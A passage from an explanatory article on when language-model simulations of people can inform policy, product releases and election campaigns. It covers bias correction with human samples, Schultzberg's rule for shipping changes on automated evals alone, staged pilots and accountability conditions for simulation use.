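The method can also compare two options. In the earlier example of 400 people judging each of two plans, the difference in support had a standard error of about 3.5 points. A simulator with a correlation of 0.5 within each group would cut that to 3.1, and one with a correlation of 0.2 would barely change it. If each person instead judges both plans, the gain in precision depends on how closely people's simulated preference for one plan over the other correlates with their real preference. Chen and colleagues note that this correlation can be much higher or lower than the correlation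 for either answer alone.

*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, by van Loon and Kanopka, derives versions for randomised experiments in which researchers measure the outcome for some participants and simulate it for all of them. These versions remain unbiased even in small samples.

### The right people and the right policy

The correction works no matter how bad the simulator is, but the people surveyed have to represent the population the city cares about. Suppose the 400 were volunteers from an online panel and 55% of them supported the toll. The method would move the simulated estimate towards 55%, whatever other residents thought. Weighting can fix this if the city knows how the volunteers differ from other residents in ways that affect their answers.

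The human data also have to concern the policy in question. The 400 residents can say whether they like the toll, but they can't show how many trips they would give up, because nobody has yet driven under it. The city might measure the simulator's error on an existing £5 toll elsewhere and subtract it from the simulated result of a £15 toll. If $p$ is the old toll and $q$ the new one, the corrected score is

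$$S(q) - e(p) = V(q) + \big[e(q) - e(p)\big]$$

The correction is right only if the simulator makes the same error at both prices. More data on the £5 toll would give a more precise estimate of $e(p)$ but no information about $e(q)$. Correcting the result for an untried policy therefore requires assuming that the simulator makes a similar error on a policy that has been tried.

### When a simulated gain can replace a trial

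Companies that change their apps hundreds of times can check that kind of assumption, because they have measured many past changes with both an automated test and a live trial on users. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out when a company could release a new change after the automated test alone. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, wrote about changes to AI products, but the reasoning applies to any simulator with a long enough record of both kinds of result.

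Each past change gives two numbers, its effect on the automated score and its effect on users. The automated test should be judged by how well the first predicts the second across changes. A test can agree with human judges about individual answers and still fail to predict how changes affect users.

As with the Tailorshop scores, noise in both measurements makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's worked example, a true squared correlation ($R^2$) of 0.6 is measured as 0.24. Since each trial has a margin of error, the company can estimate how much of the variation is noise and subtract it.

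The company then chooses the largest risk of a mistake it will accept, say 10%. Given a new change's score, it releases the change if the chance that users would not benefit is at most 10%, and drops it if the chance that they would benefit is at most 10%. It tests all other changes in a live trial. In the worked example, the company releases changes that gain more than 2.94 points on the automated test and drops those that lose more than 3.02. Even with a true $R^2$ of 0.6, about 80% of changes need a trial.

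Schultzberg tested the rule on archived headline experiments from the website Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini rated how clear each headline was about what readers would get, and the real outcome was how often people clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the corrected $R^2$ was 0.023. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so every headline went to a trial. This is reassuring about the rule, because the score was nearly useless for predicting clicks. It is weak evidence about how well language models can predict clicks, because the model rated only clarity, and people don't necessarily click on clear headlines.

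The rule is reliable only if the next change is of the same kind as the past ones. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes where the score predicts nothing within either group, yet pooling them gives a squared correlation of 0.81. The same problem arose in the example of the recycling and blood donation leaflets. A short record is also risky. In simulations with 100 past changes and a 5% limit, the actual rate of harmful or useless releases exceeded the limit in 20% of cases.

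A company that uses the rule to release or drop changes without a trial also stops collecting evidence on whether the rule works, because it no longer measures the real effects of those changes. Schultzberg proposes running trials on a random share of them anyway.

Few governments have 100 comparable policies with measured effects. A tax authority that constantly tests reminder letters might, but a finance ministry choosing a pension system does not.

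### From simulation to rollout

An authority without such a record can build one while it works. For example, a council with 20 draft letters inviting households to apply for an insulation grant could proceed as follows.

1. Simulate all 20 and keep the best five.
2. Send each of the five, and the current letter, to 2,000 randomly chosen households. If the current letter persuades 20% to apply and a new one 24%, the difference is about three times its standard error.
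3. Introduce the winner in a random half of districts first and compare them with the rest, much as Mexico did with the PROGRESA villages.
4. Write down the simulator's prediction for every letter before the pilot, and mark it against the result afterwards.

How many letters to keep in the first step depends on how good the simulator is. If real and simulated effects follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.85, the best of the 20 letters will be among the simulator's top five about nine times in ten. With a correlation of 0.4, this drops to about half the time, so the council should keep more letters. Hullman and colleagues warn that simulated rankings are less precise than they look, especially when effects are small. They cite a study in which simulations got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller effects.

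The pilot should also include one or two of the 15 rejected letters, picked at random. Otherwise the council would have results only for letters the simulator selected, and could not tell whether the simulator was rejecting good ideas. After enough rounds, the council would have the pairs of predicted and real effects that Schultzberg's rule requires.

This works for letters because a council can withdraw a bad one, but it works less well for a policy whose effects take ten years to appear, or depend on everyone being covered at once.

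### What emergency planners needed

Li and colleagues spent about 16 months with the university emergency team whose campus simulation grew to 13,000 agents. The planners knew about agent-based models but had not used them, because they doubted that the models could capture the details of a real event or how their institution worked. They also did not promise to act on the new simulation.

The planners engaged seriously with the simulation only once they could check the parts they cared about against reality. Li and colleagues therefore recommend starting with situations whose outcome people can verify. Early versions were useful even when wrong, because they prompted the planners to explain things they knew but had never written down, such as who takes which role in an evacuation. The planners' requests also changed as the simulation improved, so a specification fixed at the start would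 have missed much of what they came to want.

The team already writes a report after every major event on what worked and what failed. That report would be a natural place to record what the simulation had predicted.

### Participation and accountability

Correcting a simulator's errors doesn't make every use of it acceptable. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out that an accurate simulation of immigrants could help a government design better services or more effective deportations. They propose three conditions for using language-model simulations in policy.

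- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Past discrimination shaped the data that would normally serve as the check, so developers should also compare results with what the communities themselves report. If they can't, the policy record should state prominently that the simulation does not apply to those groups.
- The people being simulated should take part. They should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and have a formal chance to contest the results.
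- Someone should be answerable for each decision. The record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it, and the validator should be independent of whoever commissioned it.

Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on how they built and tested each simulation, and to update those reports with the simulation's successes and failures in use. Such reports fit well with recording predictions in advance. Independent validation would also make it harder for advisers to choose a simulator that scores their advice too favorably.

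They go too far in demanding that any divergence between a simulation and a community's own account count as a failure of the model. People's accounts are essential for learning what a model leaves out, but people also misjudge how they will behave, and those who attend a consultation may not be typical. When the simulation and the account disagree, a small trial would be a better way to find out which is right.

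### Simulated focus groups in election campaigns

Political parties face fewer formal checks and have less time than governments. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a party could replace a focus group, a moderated discussion among a few voters, with a simulated one. The answer depends first on what the party wants to learn. If it wants to learn how voters form opinions by talking to one another, the paper rules out simulation entirely, because simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority views.

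Whether a simulation is good enough for a party that only wants to compare messages depends on how much harm a wrong result could do and how closely the simulation is based on data about real voters. An invented persona may be good enough for an internal brainstorm. As the stakes rise, the party needs simulations based more closely on real data, and at the highest stakes it should use them only to decide what to test on real people. In an interview in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Novelli says a party should never decide whether to enter an alliance based on a simulated group.

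These rules are sensible but come from argument and other people's studies. Nobody seems to have tested whether parties that follow them make better decisions. Grounding is also a less reliable guide than it sounds, since the Columbia twins were hardly more accurate with 500 answers per person than with 14 demographic facts.

Novelli and colleagues also worry about "results shopping", in which a faction runs simulations until one supports its position. Parties already leak convenient findings from human focus groups, but those take time and money to arrange, while a party can rerun a simulated group within minutes. Novelli and colleagues argue that it matters who commissions the simulations, who sees the raw output and who decides between conflicting results.
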